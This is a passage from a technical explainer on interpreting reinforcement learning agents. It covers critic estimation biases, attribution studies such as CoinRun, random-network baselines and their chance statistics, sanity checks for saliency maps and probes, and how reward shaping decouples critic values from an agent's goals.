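Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 1, and each estimate is independently 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two averages 1.15. With twelve such actions, the highest estimate is almost always 1.3. Bootstrapping then carries the overestimate back to earlier states.

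Double DQN reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and taking its value from another. If the two networks' errors were independent, the chosen action's value would average 1, the correct value. In practice, the second network is an older copy of the first, so the two share some errors and part of the bias can remain.

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) proves that overestimation can arise even without an explicit maximum, when training adjusts the policy towards actions the critic rates highly, because some of those ratings are high by mistake. The paper's method, TD3, uses the lower of two critics' estimates. In the two-action example, the lower of two such estimates averages 0.85, which is an underestimate. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) derives this underestimation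 for TD3.

More recent measurements show errors in both directions. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) compared critics' estimates at the start of an episode with the returns the agents then received, averaging over 25 episodes and five training runs. DDPG, the method that TD3 modifies, noticeably overestimated the returns in most of the robot tasks. A more cautious variant mostly underestimated them after an initial phase. PPO's critic is less prone to overestimation because its targets contain no maximum, but it can still make the errors that Ilyas and colleagues measured.

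Some methods make the critic pessimistic on purpose. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything for itself. If the critic overrates an action that nobody in the recordings took, no experience will correct it. Conservative Q-Learning, a method from 2020, therefore adds a penalty to the critic's training. In its most common form, the penalty for a recorded state $s$ and action $a_{\text{rec}}$ is

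$$\alpha\left(\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s, a_{\text{rec}})\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets its strength. The first term pushes every action's value down, and pushes hardest on the actions with the highest estimates. The second pushes the recorded action's value back up. An action that never appears in the recordings gets only the downward push.

Suppose all the recordings come from agents that ate bread in a room where they could also have walked to a cake. The critic may end up with a very low value for the cake, even though it is worth 1.62, because no recorded agent ate it. The low value is a sensible precaution, but it is no longer a plain estimate of return. An analyst would be wrong to conclude from it that the agent had learned to dislike cake.

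### Rescaled rewards and unfamiliar states

PPO implementations often rescale rewards before using them to train the critic, usually by dividing them by a running measure of how much returns vary. If that measure is 4, the bread's value appears as 0.25 and the perfect agent's cake value as about 0.41. The order stays the same, but the numbers are no longer in the task's units. The divisor also changes during training, so a value may rise from one saved copy to the next because the scale changed.

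Clipping, which cuts off rewards beyond a limit, can change the order as well. If an engineer clips rewards at 1, the critic trains on a reward of only 1 for the cake, and the cake's value for the agent that always reaches it falls to 0.81, below the bread's. In the 2018 experiments, the PPO agents' rewards were normalised and clipped to between −10 and 10, while the TRPO agents' rewards were neither normalised nor clipped. An analyst needs the training code or a record of these settings before comparing values across agents.

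The critic also outputs a value for states the agent has never visited. These states are off-distribution, meaning unlike those the network was trained on. If the analyst puts bread and cake in the same room for the first time, the critic's training data contains no return for that room, so its value depends on what the network learned about other rooms. This is a particular risk when she builds pairs of states that differ in one object, because the edited state may never occur in play.

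### Tracing a critic's value to objects on the screen

"Understanding RL Vision" (2020) examines a critic in unusual detail. Its agent plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to collect a coin at the end. The agent trained with PPO for about two billion steps. A single network takes in one 64-by-64-pixel image and outputs a value and nine action scores. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward, so the value approximates the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time.

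To find out what the value depended on, the team worked from a hidden layer in the middle of the network. Let $A(x)$ be that layer's activations for an image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, from the layer to the value. Their method, integrated gradients, gradually scales the activations up from zero and adds up how much each one changes the value along the way:

$$\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha \;\odot\; A(x)$$

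The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each activation by its own total. These products add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, the difference between the value for this image and the value with the layer switched off. The team approximated the integral with ten steps.

They then grouped the activations into a few features and worked out what each responded to by looking at images that triggered it strongly. One feature detected coins, another buzzsaws and another enemies moving left. Coloured circles over the game image showed where each feature raised or lowered the value. Coins usually raised it and hazards usually lowered it, as we would expect from an accurate forecast of success.

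There were exceptions. A buzzsaw sometimes raised the value at one position and lowered it at the next. The team's best guess was that the network was splitting credit between things that tend to occur together. The end of the level, for example, always has a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when they come into view. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Its forecasts would be almost identical, so the negative contribution wouldn't be evidence that the agent prefers to avoid walls. For the same reason, a positive contribution from the coin doesn't show whether the agent values the coin or the end of the level. Researchers later tested this by moving the coin.

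The agent failed about one level in 200. The team stepped through some of these failures and could usually see the cause. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw. The network had no memory, so the agent drifted too far right and could not avoid the buzzsaw when it reappeared. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. Unlucky random action choices often contributed, so a failure didn't always mean that the network had misread the scene.

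The researchers looked for errors in the value estimate by searching for moments with unusually high or low advantage estimates, which indicate that events had differed sharply from the forecast. In one case, the value rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did. Either could still have appeared in a ranking of single images by value, as a strong reaction to an object that wasn't there.

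The team tested their reading by editing the network. If $v$ is the direction in the hidden layer that corresponds to buzzsaws, multiplying the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes whatever the layer carries in that direction. They ran the original and edited agents on 10,000 levels each. Blinding the agent to buzzsaws raised the share of levels lost to them from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while losses to left-moving enemies stayed at 0.16 per cent. Blinding it to left-moving enemies raised those losses from 0.16 to 4.69 per cent and left buzzsaw losses almost unchanged. Losses to right-moving enemies also rose in the second test, from 0.12 to 0.97 per cent, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

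This is much stronger evidence than the coloured circles alone, because the reading predicted which kind of failure each edit would cause. But the reading was incomplete. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent lost 32.20 per cent of levels to them, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. Because the value and the action scores share the edited layer, counting failures shows that the features matter to the agent's play but doesn't directly test how much each one contributes to the value.

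The reading also depended on varied training. The team trained other agents on a fixed set of 100 levels, and one completed 99.96 per cent of those levels but only 62 per cent of new ones. An agent trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99 per cent of both. When training used only 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level and depended on irrelevant background objects, which suggests that the network had memorised how long each level had left to run. Its forecasts could therefore be accurate on the training levels without reflecting the coins and hazards at all.

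### Explaining behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The CoinRun circles explain why the critic's forecast was high or low, but not, by themselves, why the agent jumped or which information helped it succeed. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) argue that earlier explanation methods often mix up these questions. Their framework, SVERL, separately explains an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and predictions of those outcomes.

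For each, SVERL assigns credit to the features of a state, such as the contents of each square on a board. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The calculation reveals the features one at a time, records how much the quantity of interest changes with each, and averages over every possible order. For two features, the credit of the first is

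$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,f(1) - f(\text{none})\,\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,f(1,2) - f(2)\,\right]$$

where $f$ is the quantity when only the listed features are known. For behaviour, $f$ is the probability of an action. For outcomes, it is the return the agent would actually earn if it had to act in this state with only those features. For predictions, it is the best guess at the critic's estimate from those features alone, with the agent's behaviour unchanged.

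In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car passes two junctions, each with a sign that gives the direction and distance to its destination. The first sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the second points left and reads 2 miles. Each move costs 1 and arrival pays 10, so the car's return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. At the first junction, both turnings lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, the wrong turning takes the car off the map and ends the episode. Direction and distance turn out to get equal credit, and each receives the following amounts:

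| | Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | Outcome (return earned) | Prediction (estimated return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign makes the car turn right, but this does not affect its return because turning left would have been just as good. The sign does lower the forecast from 8.5, the average over the two junctions, to 8. Either feature is enough to show that the car is at the junction worth 8, so the direction's credit is half of 8 − 8.5 plus half of 8 − 8, or −0.25. The credit is negative because the arrow shows that the car is still far from its destination, but an analyst who saw only this number might conclude that the arrow was bad for the car.

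An accurate forecast can also fail to show what matters to the outcome. Beechey and colleagues consider a perfect noughts-and-crosses player facing a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw. In one position, the player must block a line or lose. The opponent's two marks get the most credit for the outcome, because the player needs to see them to block. No square gets any credit for a perfectly accurate critic's prediction, because the expected return is zero in every position.

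The numbers depend on what the analyst assumes about missing features. SVERL fills them in by averaging over the states the agent visits that match the known features. In the driving example, the car follows only the arrows, but distance gets half the credit for its behaviour because either feature identifies the junction on this route. Filling in the missing features independently of the known ones would give no credit to a feature the policy ignores, but it can create states that never occur, such as a sign pointing left at 10 miles. The exact calculation is also close to its practical limit in the paper's Minesweeper example, which has 16 squares and about 175,000 states, so larger problems require approximations.

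The separation also helps with the bread and cake example. Suppose the only feature is which food the room contains, and the two starting rooms count equally. For the agent that always reaches the cake, the average value is 1.31, and seeing cake raises the forecast by 0.31. For the clumsy agent, the average is 0.905, and seeing cake lowers the forecast by about 0.1. The negative sign means this agent earns less, on average, when it starts in the cake room. It doesn't mean the agent avoids cake, and if the agent can't choose its room, we can't infer from the forecast whether it would.

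## Comparing a trained agent with an untrained network

The analyst's evidence about the lantern was that it ranked ninth in one untrained network and second in one trained agent. Two networks with unrelated scores would often differ by seven places. To find out whether training caused the change, she needs to compare more networks and estimate how much an object's rank varies by chance.

### The procedure

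She first chooses one set of states to give to every network. Every action she compares must be available in all of these states, because masked scores would distort the averages. Recordings of a trained agent's play contain mostly situations that this agent brings about, while recordings of random play may contain few that it has encountered before. A mixture of the two, chosen before she sees any rankings, is a reasonable compromise. If the training code rescales inputs by their running averages, the untrained networks need the same rescaling.

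An untrained network takes almost no compute to create, so the researcher can create a hundred. Training takes far more, so she might train ten agents, each with a different seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the random choices made during training. She also saves each agent's initial weights so that she can compare the trained agent with its own starting point.

For each network, she subtracts the mean score in each state, averages every action over the states and ranks the actions from 1 (highest) to $n$. For a critic, she ranks the states by $V(s)$ instead. She then compares pairs of networks with four measures:

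- The rank change of an item is its place in the first ranking minus its place in the second, so a positive number is a rise.
- The top-choice change is the share of states in which the two networks' highest-scoring actions differ. She can also check whether the top item of the averaged ranking differs.
- Kendall's tau compares whole rankings. If $C$ pairs of items stand in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then $\tau = (C-D)\,/\,\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)$. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.
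- The divergence between two policies uses the probabilities as well as the order. A common choice, averaged over the states, is

$$D(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_2) = \sum_a \pi_1(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_2(a \mid s)}$$

Divergence from an untrained policy is easy to misread because it measures how strongly the trained agent favours some objects over others, not which ones it favours. If the untrained policy gives all twelve objects the same probability, an agent that takes the lantern 90 per cent of the time and spreads the rest evenly has a divergence of 1.92, and so does an agent that does the same with the rope.

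The interval around each result has to be based on variation between networks. Scores from one network for five hundred states are not independent observations, because the same weights produced them all. To calculate the interval, a researcher can resample whole networks with replacement, recompute the measure each time and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of results.

A researcher should run the comparison on three sets of pairs: trained with untrained, untrained with untrained, and trained with trained. The second set shows what the procedure returns when neither network has learned any preferences. The third shows whether separately trained agents agree with one another, and it provides most of the evidence.

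### What chance alone produces

If two orderings of $n$ items are unrelated, any place in the first can go with any place in the second. Of the $n^2$ combinations, $2(n-d)$ differ by exactly $d$ places, so the mean absolute rank change is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{d=1}^{n-1} 2d\,(n-d) = \frac{n^2-1}{3n}$$

Similar counting gives the other chance levels:

| Two unrelated orderings | 10 items | 12 items |
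|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute rank change | 3.3 places | 4.0 places |
| Chance that the top item changes | 90% | 92% |
| Expected number of items rising seven places or more | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| Chance that at least one item does so | 52% | 82% |
| Average rise of the item that starts last | 4.5 places | 5.5 places |
| Standard deviation of Kendall's tau around zero | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The agent's favourite object would therefore appear to change with training nine times in ten even if the two networks were unrelated. The figure for the last item reflects regression to the mean. An item at the bottom can only stay there or rise, so an object the agent "used to ignore" will nearly always rank higher after training.

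How surprising the lantern's rise is depends on when the analyst picked it. If she had named it in advance, an object starting ninth would have a one in six chance of finishing first or second. But if she looked down the list of twelve and wrote about the biggest riser, there was an 82 per cent chance that some object had risen at least seven places.

These figures assume that the two orderings are unrelated. An agent compared with its own initial weights will show smaller changes early in training, while its ranking still resembles the initial one. A mean rank change near the chance level shows only that training has erased the initial order, and the new order could still be arbitrary.

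Using more untrained networks doesn't solve this problem for action scores. Initialisation normally draws the output weights for every action from the same distribution, so over many untrained networks each of the twelve objects has an average rank of 6.5. Any agent that ranks the lantern second therefore shows an average rise of 4.5 places, which adds no information to the rank itself.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal test that makes the limit plain. Compute a statistic $T$ for the trained network and for $B$ randomised ones, and take

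$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{T_{\text{random}} \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

where a small $\hat p$ means that random networks rarely do as well. With 100 untrained networks, about 17 will put the lantern first or second, which gives a $\hat p$ of about 0.18. Even if the trained agent had put it first, $\hat p$ would be about 0.09. With twelve objects, the rank of one object in one trained agent can't be expected to pass the usual threshold of 0.05, however many baselines the analyst draws.

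Several trained agents can pass this test, and five of them are more useful here than a thousand untrained ones. If each agent's ranking were arbitrary, the chance that all five would put the lantern in the top two would be $(1/6)^5$, or about 1 in 7,800. Even allowing for the twelve objects she could have picked, the chance is less than 1 in 600.

Critic values need a different treatment because states, unlike actions, are not interchangeable to an untrained network. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. If such a network has no bias terms, doubling the brightness of an image exactly doubles the network's output. For images that differ only in brightness, half of all untrained critics will therefore rank the brightest first, and the other half the darkest first. Suppose the trained critic ranks bright images highest because a lit lantern means a short walk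 to the door. Kendall's tau will then be 1 with about half of the baselines and −1 with the rest. The average is zero, which matches the table's null, but a comparison with any single baseline would show perfect agreement or perfect disagreement. For critics, the analyst therefore has to simulate the chance level with many untrained networks rather than taking it from a formula.

### Why an untrained network is not neutral

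An untrained policy can assign nearly equal probabilities and still produce a ranking that looks as definite as any other. Many PPO implementations start the policy's output layer with very small weights, often scaled by 0.01, so that the agent explores evenly at first. If the twelve scores would have had a standard deviation of 1 without this scaling, they have one of 0.01 with it, and the probabilities range from about 8.2 to 8.5 per cent. The agent picks the second-ranked object less than 2 per cent more often than the ninth. A ranking discards the size of the gaps, so this small difference becomes seven places, and a first small update can undo it. Ranks in such a network are arbitrary, and the analyst should check the probabilities before describing what the untrained agent "preferred".

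The arbitrary order is nevertheless consistent from state to state within one network. Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, uses a known result about very wide networks to describe how the outputs for two inputs vary together over random draws of the weights. For one hidden layer of ReLU units without bias terms, the formula implies a correlation of

$$\rho = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

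where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs, treated as vectors. At 30 degrees the correlation is 0.88. At 90 degrees, where the inputs have nothing in common, it is still 0.32. Raw pixel values are never negative, so no two images are more than 90 degrees apart, and an object that scores high in one image will tend to score high in all of them. Averaging over more states doesn't remove this. An untrained network can have a clear favourite across the whole cellar because of how its weights happened to fall.

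Adamczyk's main interest is in how untrained agents move. In his toy model, the agent's output is a step in some direction, and nearby positions produce similar steps, so the path is nearly straight at first. If $c$ is the first step, the departure from a straight line after $t$ steps is at most

$$\left|(s_t - s_0) - ct\right| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\, L_a L_\pi\, t^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest possible move, $L_\pi$ limits how fast the action changes with position, and $L_a$ limits how much a change in action changes the next position. If $L_a$ is 1, $L_\pi$ is 0.02 and the first step has full length, then after ten steps the agent is off the line by at most a tenth of the distance it would have covered along it. In simulations with two hidden layers of 256 units, a size often used in reinforcement learning, untrained policies followed nearly straight paths and often missed a narrow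 gap in a barrier. Redrawing the weights at every step produced wandering paths instead. An outside observer could easily mistake the straight paths for purposeful behavior. Because the paths are so straight, states recorded from one untrained agent cover only a few directions, which is another reason to draw the fixed set from a mix of sources.

Structure of this kind is sometimes enough to do the task. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each of three small network designs and ran every network for 20 episodes without training. One of the five tasks was CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Over 3 per cent of the networks without hidden layers averaged above 195 out of 200, which counts as solving the task, so a hundred such networks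 used as untrained baselines would include about three that solve it.

The result doesn't carry over directly to large agents. CartPole has only four input numbers and two actions, and the researchers used much smaller networks and drew much larger weights than deep-learning code normally starts with. They took the result as evidence that the benchmark is trivial. It also gives the analyst a reason to measure how well her untrained networks perform before treating them as examples of incompetence.

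### What a reliable shift shows

Suppose the analyst does all this, and the lantern's average rank over ten trained agents is 2.1. By chance, the average would fall between about 4.4 and 8.6 in 95 per cent of cases. She can conclude that training moved this output in the same direction each time.

She can't yet tell why the lantern's score rose. Its light may shorten the walk to the door, as she suspects. The lantern also hangs near the starting point, so agents may pick it up often and its score may get more updates. Or its picture may resemble the door's brass handle, so that updates favouring the handle also raise the lantern's score through shared weights. All ten agents had the same cellar and training code, so any of these causes would produce agreement between seeds. The untrained baseline differs from the trained agents in all of these respects, so comparing them can't separate the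 causes.

### Explanations that also worked on random networks

Researchers who study image classifiers and language models faced the same difficulty earlier, and their tests show how much the choice of comparison matters. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image on which a network's answer supposedly depends. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the highlighting changed. The highlighting from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change. It looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs neither a trained network nor training data. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test because their highlighting did change.

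Integrated gradients, the method behind the coloured circles on the CoinRun critic, had mixed results. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised many layers. But the rank correlation with the original map, counting plus and minus signs, fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The shape therefore reflected the image, and only the signs depended on the trained weights. The CoinRun team interpreted the signs and supported its interpretation by editing the network, so this result doesn't undermine its conclusions.

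In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that the images no longer predicted the labels. They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of these labels, although it could only guess on new images. Maps from this network still traced the digits plausibly enough to mislead someone judging by eye.

Later work qualified these verdicts. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. If a picture contains one object, a map from any network may highlight it. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed the test because its maps looked different from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found near-zero rank correlations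 for integrated gradients once the last layer was random, and cautioned that results depend on how one draws the random weights. The cellar analyst's comparison likewise depends on which states she chooses and how she draws the random weights. If the lantern is the only conspicuous thing in those states, even random networks will react to it.

Other researchers keep the trained network and randomise the labels instead. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check that trains a second probe on meaningless labels, such as a random part of speech for each distinct word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the meaningless one. If a flexible probe does well on both, its success may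 reflect its own capacity to memorise. On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes with similar accuracy.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes what a low selectivity means. Its probe reached 74.48 per cent on the random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones, although the paper's other tests had suggested that this probe learned very little by itself. The random-label check assumes that a network's activations can't contain information about random labels, but if each word always has the same random label, a probe can predict the label from activations that identify the word.

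*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as the remedy for probes that succeed only because of their capacity, and newer studies design the control to test a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at that position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by 0.284 on average in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A probe for "sees the lantern"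 in the cellar agent would need a similar control for time since the start of the episode.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the random-network test to sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. In the standard evaluation, a language model writes a description of each feature, and the score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings the scores were similar, and for the largest model the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. When they replaced the input embeddings with fresh noise at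 every word, the score fell to near chance, so the evaluation can produce low scores, although it didn't do so for random weights.

Heap and colleagues don't conclude that the autoencoders found nothing in the trained models. Trained and random networks did differ in how many different tokens (words or pieces of words) activated a feature. Features from random networks mostly responded to one token, such as "trainers" or "Stark", while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also larger for small models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier studies, including one on chess, in which trained models clearly beat random ones. They suggest that language may be a special case, because its concepts are rare and line up with words. A game-playing agent might be closer to the chess models, but this needs to be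 tested by running the baseline.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the measuring tool, a sparse autoencoder, instead of the model. They froze parts of the autoencoder at random values, or let them change only slightly, and trained the rest on a normal language model. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at identifying a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers used features to edit the model's output. On artificial data with known features, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while accounting for 71 per cent of the variation. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations well and give readable descriptions without finding the features that make up the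 data.

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "active" regions, because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper tests BERT, a language model, against 100 randomised copies. Probes for whether a film review is positive did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only at the middle layers. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but so do the words themselves, and random layers preserve much of it.

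The paper also answers several objections, including the objection that better methods will fix these failures without more statistics. It replies that most of the fixes so far, including random baselines and limits on probe capacity, are statistical remedies introduced one at a time. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. The analyst's first ranking would be acceptable as exploratory work.

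Even a result that beats every random network can fit more than one explanation. In the paper's example, an input is copied to two internal nodes, and the output switches on if either node is on. Switching off either node alone changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep the output on. Each node alone therefore fully explains the normal behaviour. A researcher can see that both nodes are connected to the output only by forcing them on one at a time while the input is off.

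### Stronger controls

The closest counterpart to shuffled labels is an agent trained on shuffled rewards. It goes through the same number of updates, and its weights grow in similar ways, but nothing it does affects when reward arrives. An image classifier always has labels to shuffle, but the cellar gives reward only at the door, so an agent that never learns the way there soon has no rewards to shuffle. The analyst can avoid this by giving the control agent rewards on a schedule copied from a normal run. If the lantern rises in these agents too, the reward for leaving can't be the reason.

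Agents trained on a different reward still learn, but they learn a different task. Suppose the analyst rewards agents for reaching an alcove beside the start, where the lantern doesn't help. If the lantern still rises to second place, its rank probably comes from something the two tasks share, such as the lantern's position. If it stays in the middle, its rise in the original agents depended on the task. The cause could then be the reward itself or something the reward made agents do, such as walking past the lantern more often.

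Checkpoints saved earlier in training show the order of events, and they require no extra training if the engineers kept them. If the lantern already ranked second before the agent had ever left the cellar, the reward at the door did not cause that ranking. Comparing checkpoints saved close together also shows how much of the change in ranking is policy churn.

Another control is to train only the output layer and leave all the layers below it, the trunk, at their random initial values. If such an agent also ranks the lantern second, the ranking doesn't show that the original agent learned to recognise lanterns, because random layers already keep enough of the picture to tell a lantern from a rope. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a related experiment on a small language model, in which probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained word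 embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. After random layers, the figure fell to about 38 per cent. The final trained layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, but much of the apparent map was already in the embeddings. A comparison with a fully random network would not have revealed this, because its embeddings are random too.

Comparing the agent with another competent policy, rather than an untrained network, shows only what is particular to this agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, Lee (2022) argues that an agent's value and policy networks are a poor basis for explanation by themselves because they were not built to predict what would have happened otherwise. He looks for states where switching to a baseline policy would change the later reward most, and he demonstrated this method on a small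 grid world and blackjack.

The choice of baseline determines which states appear important. Beside the lantern, the cellar agent's expected return is 7.3 if it takes the lantern, while a competent agent that walks past has an expected return of 5.3, a difference of 2. At the threshold of the door, both agents leave at once and collect 10, so the difference is zero and the lantern state ranks as more important. If the baseline is instead an untrained policy with an expected return of about 1 in either place, the differences become about 6.3 and 9, and stepping through the open door ranks as the more important decision. The analyst's ten trained agents can serve as competent baselines for one another. If nine of them take the lantern and one does not, that one agent's choice is the one to explain.

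## Why values do not determine goals

With enough seeds and the right controls, the analyst can show that training raised the critic's value for holding the lantern. But she can only partly infer the agent's goal from the critic's values, even if they are exact. Agents with different rewards can behave identically while their critics assign different values, and a value is the total reward that follows a state, so it doesn't show where that reward came from.

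### Reward shaping changes values but not the best behaviour

Engineers often add rewards for partial progress so that an agent finds a distant reward sooner, but this practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it learned to circle its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a small example of the same fault. Each move carries a penalty of 1 and some moves in the right direction earn an extra 3, so the agent gets more reward from riding in a circle than from reaching a goal worth 100.

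Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer picks any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state and zero to the end of the episode. The new reward is

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a whole episode, the return becomes

$$G'_0 = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t + \sum_t \left[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\right] = G_0 - \Phi(s_0)$$

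Each later state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Only the potential of the first state remains, and nothing the agent does can change that. For every policy, therefore,

$$V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad A'(s,a) = A(s,a)$$

If two states have values of 1.0 and 0.5, and potential-based shaping assigns them potentials of 0.8 and 0, an accurate critic trained on the shaped reward outputs 0.2 and 0.5, because shaping subtracts each state's potential from its value. An agent trained on the original reward and another trained on the shaped reward could therefore behave identically everywhere while their critics rank these states in opposite orders, even though both critics are accurate for the rewards they were trained on.

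The extra reward can even reverse the order of two states' values, so that the state it encourages has the lower one. In the cellar, the agent's state is worth 8.1 when it holds the lantern and 5.9 when it is one step further on in the dark without it. An engineer who wants agents to discover the lantern sooner might set the potential to 4 while the agent holds it and 0 otherwise. Picking it up then earns 0.9 × 4, or 3.6. The agent later loses 0.4 on each of the next two steps and 4 on leaving, and after discounting these deductions total exactly 3.6. The critic's value for holding the lantern is now 4.1, below the 5.9 for walking on without it. Beside the lantern, the agent's action values are still 7.3 for taking it and 5.3 for walking past, so it still prefers taking the lantern. But an analyst comparing the two state values might conclude that the agent had learned to avoid it.

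Shaping preserves the order of actions within a state and the gaps between their values, because it subtracts the same $\Phi(s)$ from each one. Comparisons between states are lost unless the analyst knows the potential and adds it back. *Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of course notes, points out the extreme case: if the potential equals the best achievable value of each state, the best policy's state values are zero everywhere. The expected shaped reward for each action is then its original advantage, so an agent could act perfectly by looking one step ahead, even with a critic that output zero in every state.

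PPO's one-step difference also stays the same if the critic's values shift by exactly $-\Phi$:

$$r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \gamma\left[V(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+1})\right] - \left[V(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \delta_t$$

In practice, two neural critics would make different errors along the way, so the two training runs wouldn't match step for step.

A similar offset can arise without any extra reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but whose initial action values are higher by the potential $\Phi(s)$. Both make the same updates, so their values differ by $\Phi(s)$ throughout learning, yet for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable.

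Ng and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the best policy is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) repeats the warning that a badly designed reward can change the best policy. In a single known environment, however, many other changes also preserve the best policy. This makes the analyst's problem harder, because she sees the agent in only one cellar.

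### Recovering the reward from exact action values

Exact action values contain more information than behaviour does. Subtracting the discounted value of what follows leaves the expected immediate reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r \mid s,a\right] = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s') \mid s,a\right]$$

To calculate the rewards, the analyst needs the discount factor, the policy, the value of every action and a model of where each action leads. For taking the lantern, she gets 7.3 − 0.9 × 8.1, which is about zero, so taking the lantern earns no reward. For leaving by the door, she gets 10. In the shaped version, she would get 7.3 − 0.9 × 4.1, or about 3.6, for taking the lantern. This is the correct reward from training, including the engineer's bonus, but it doesn't show that the engineer cared only about the door.

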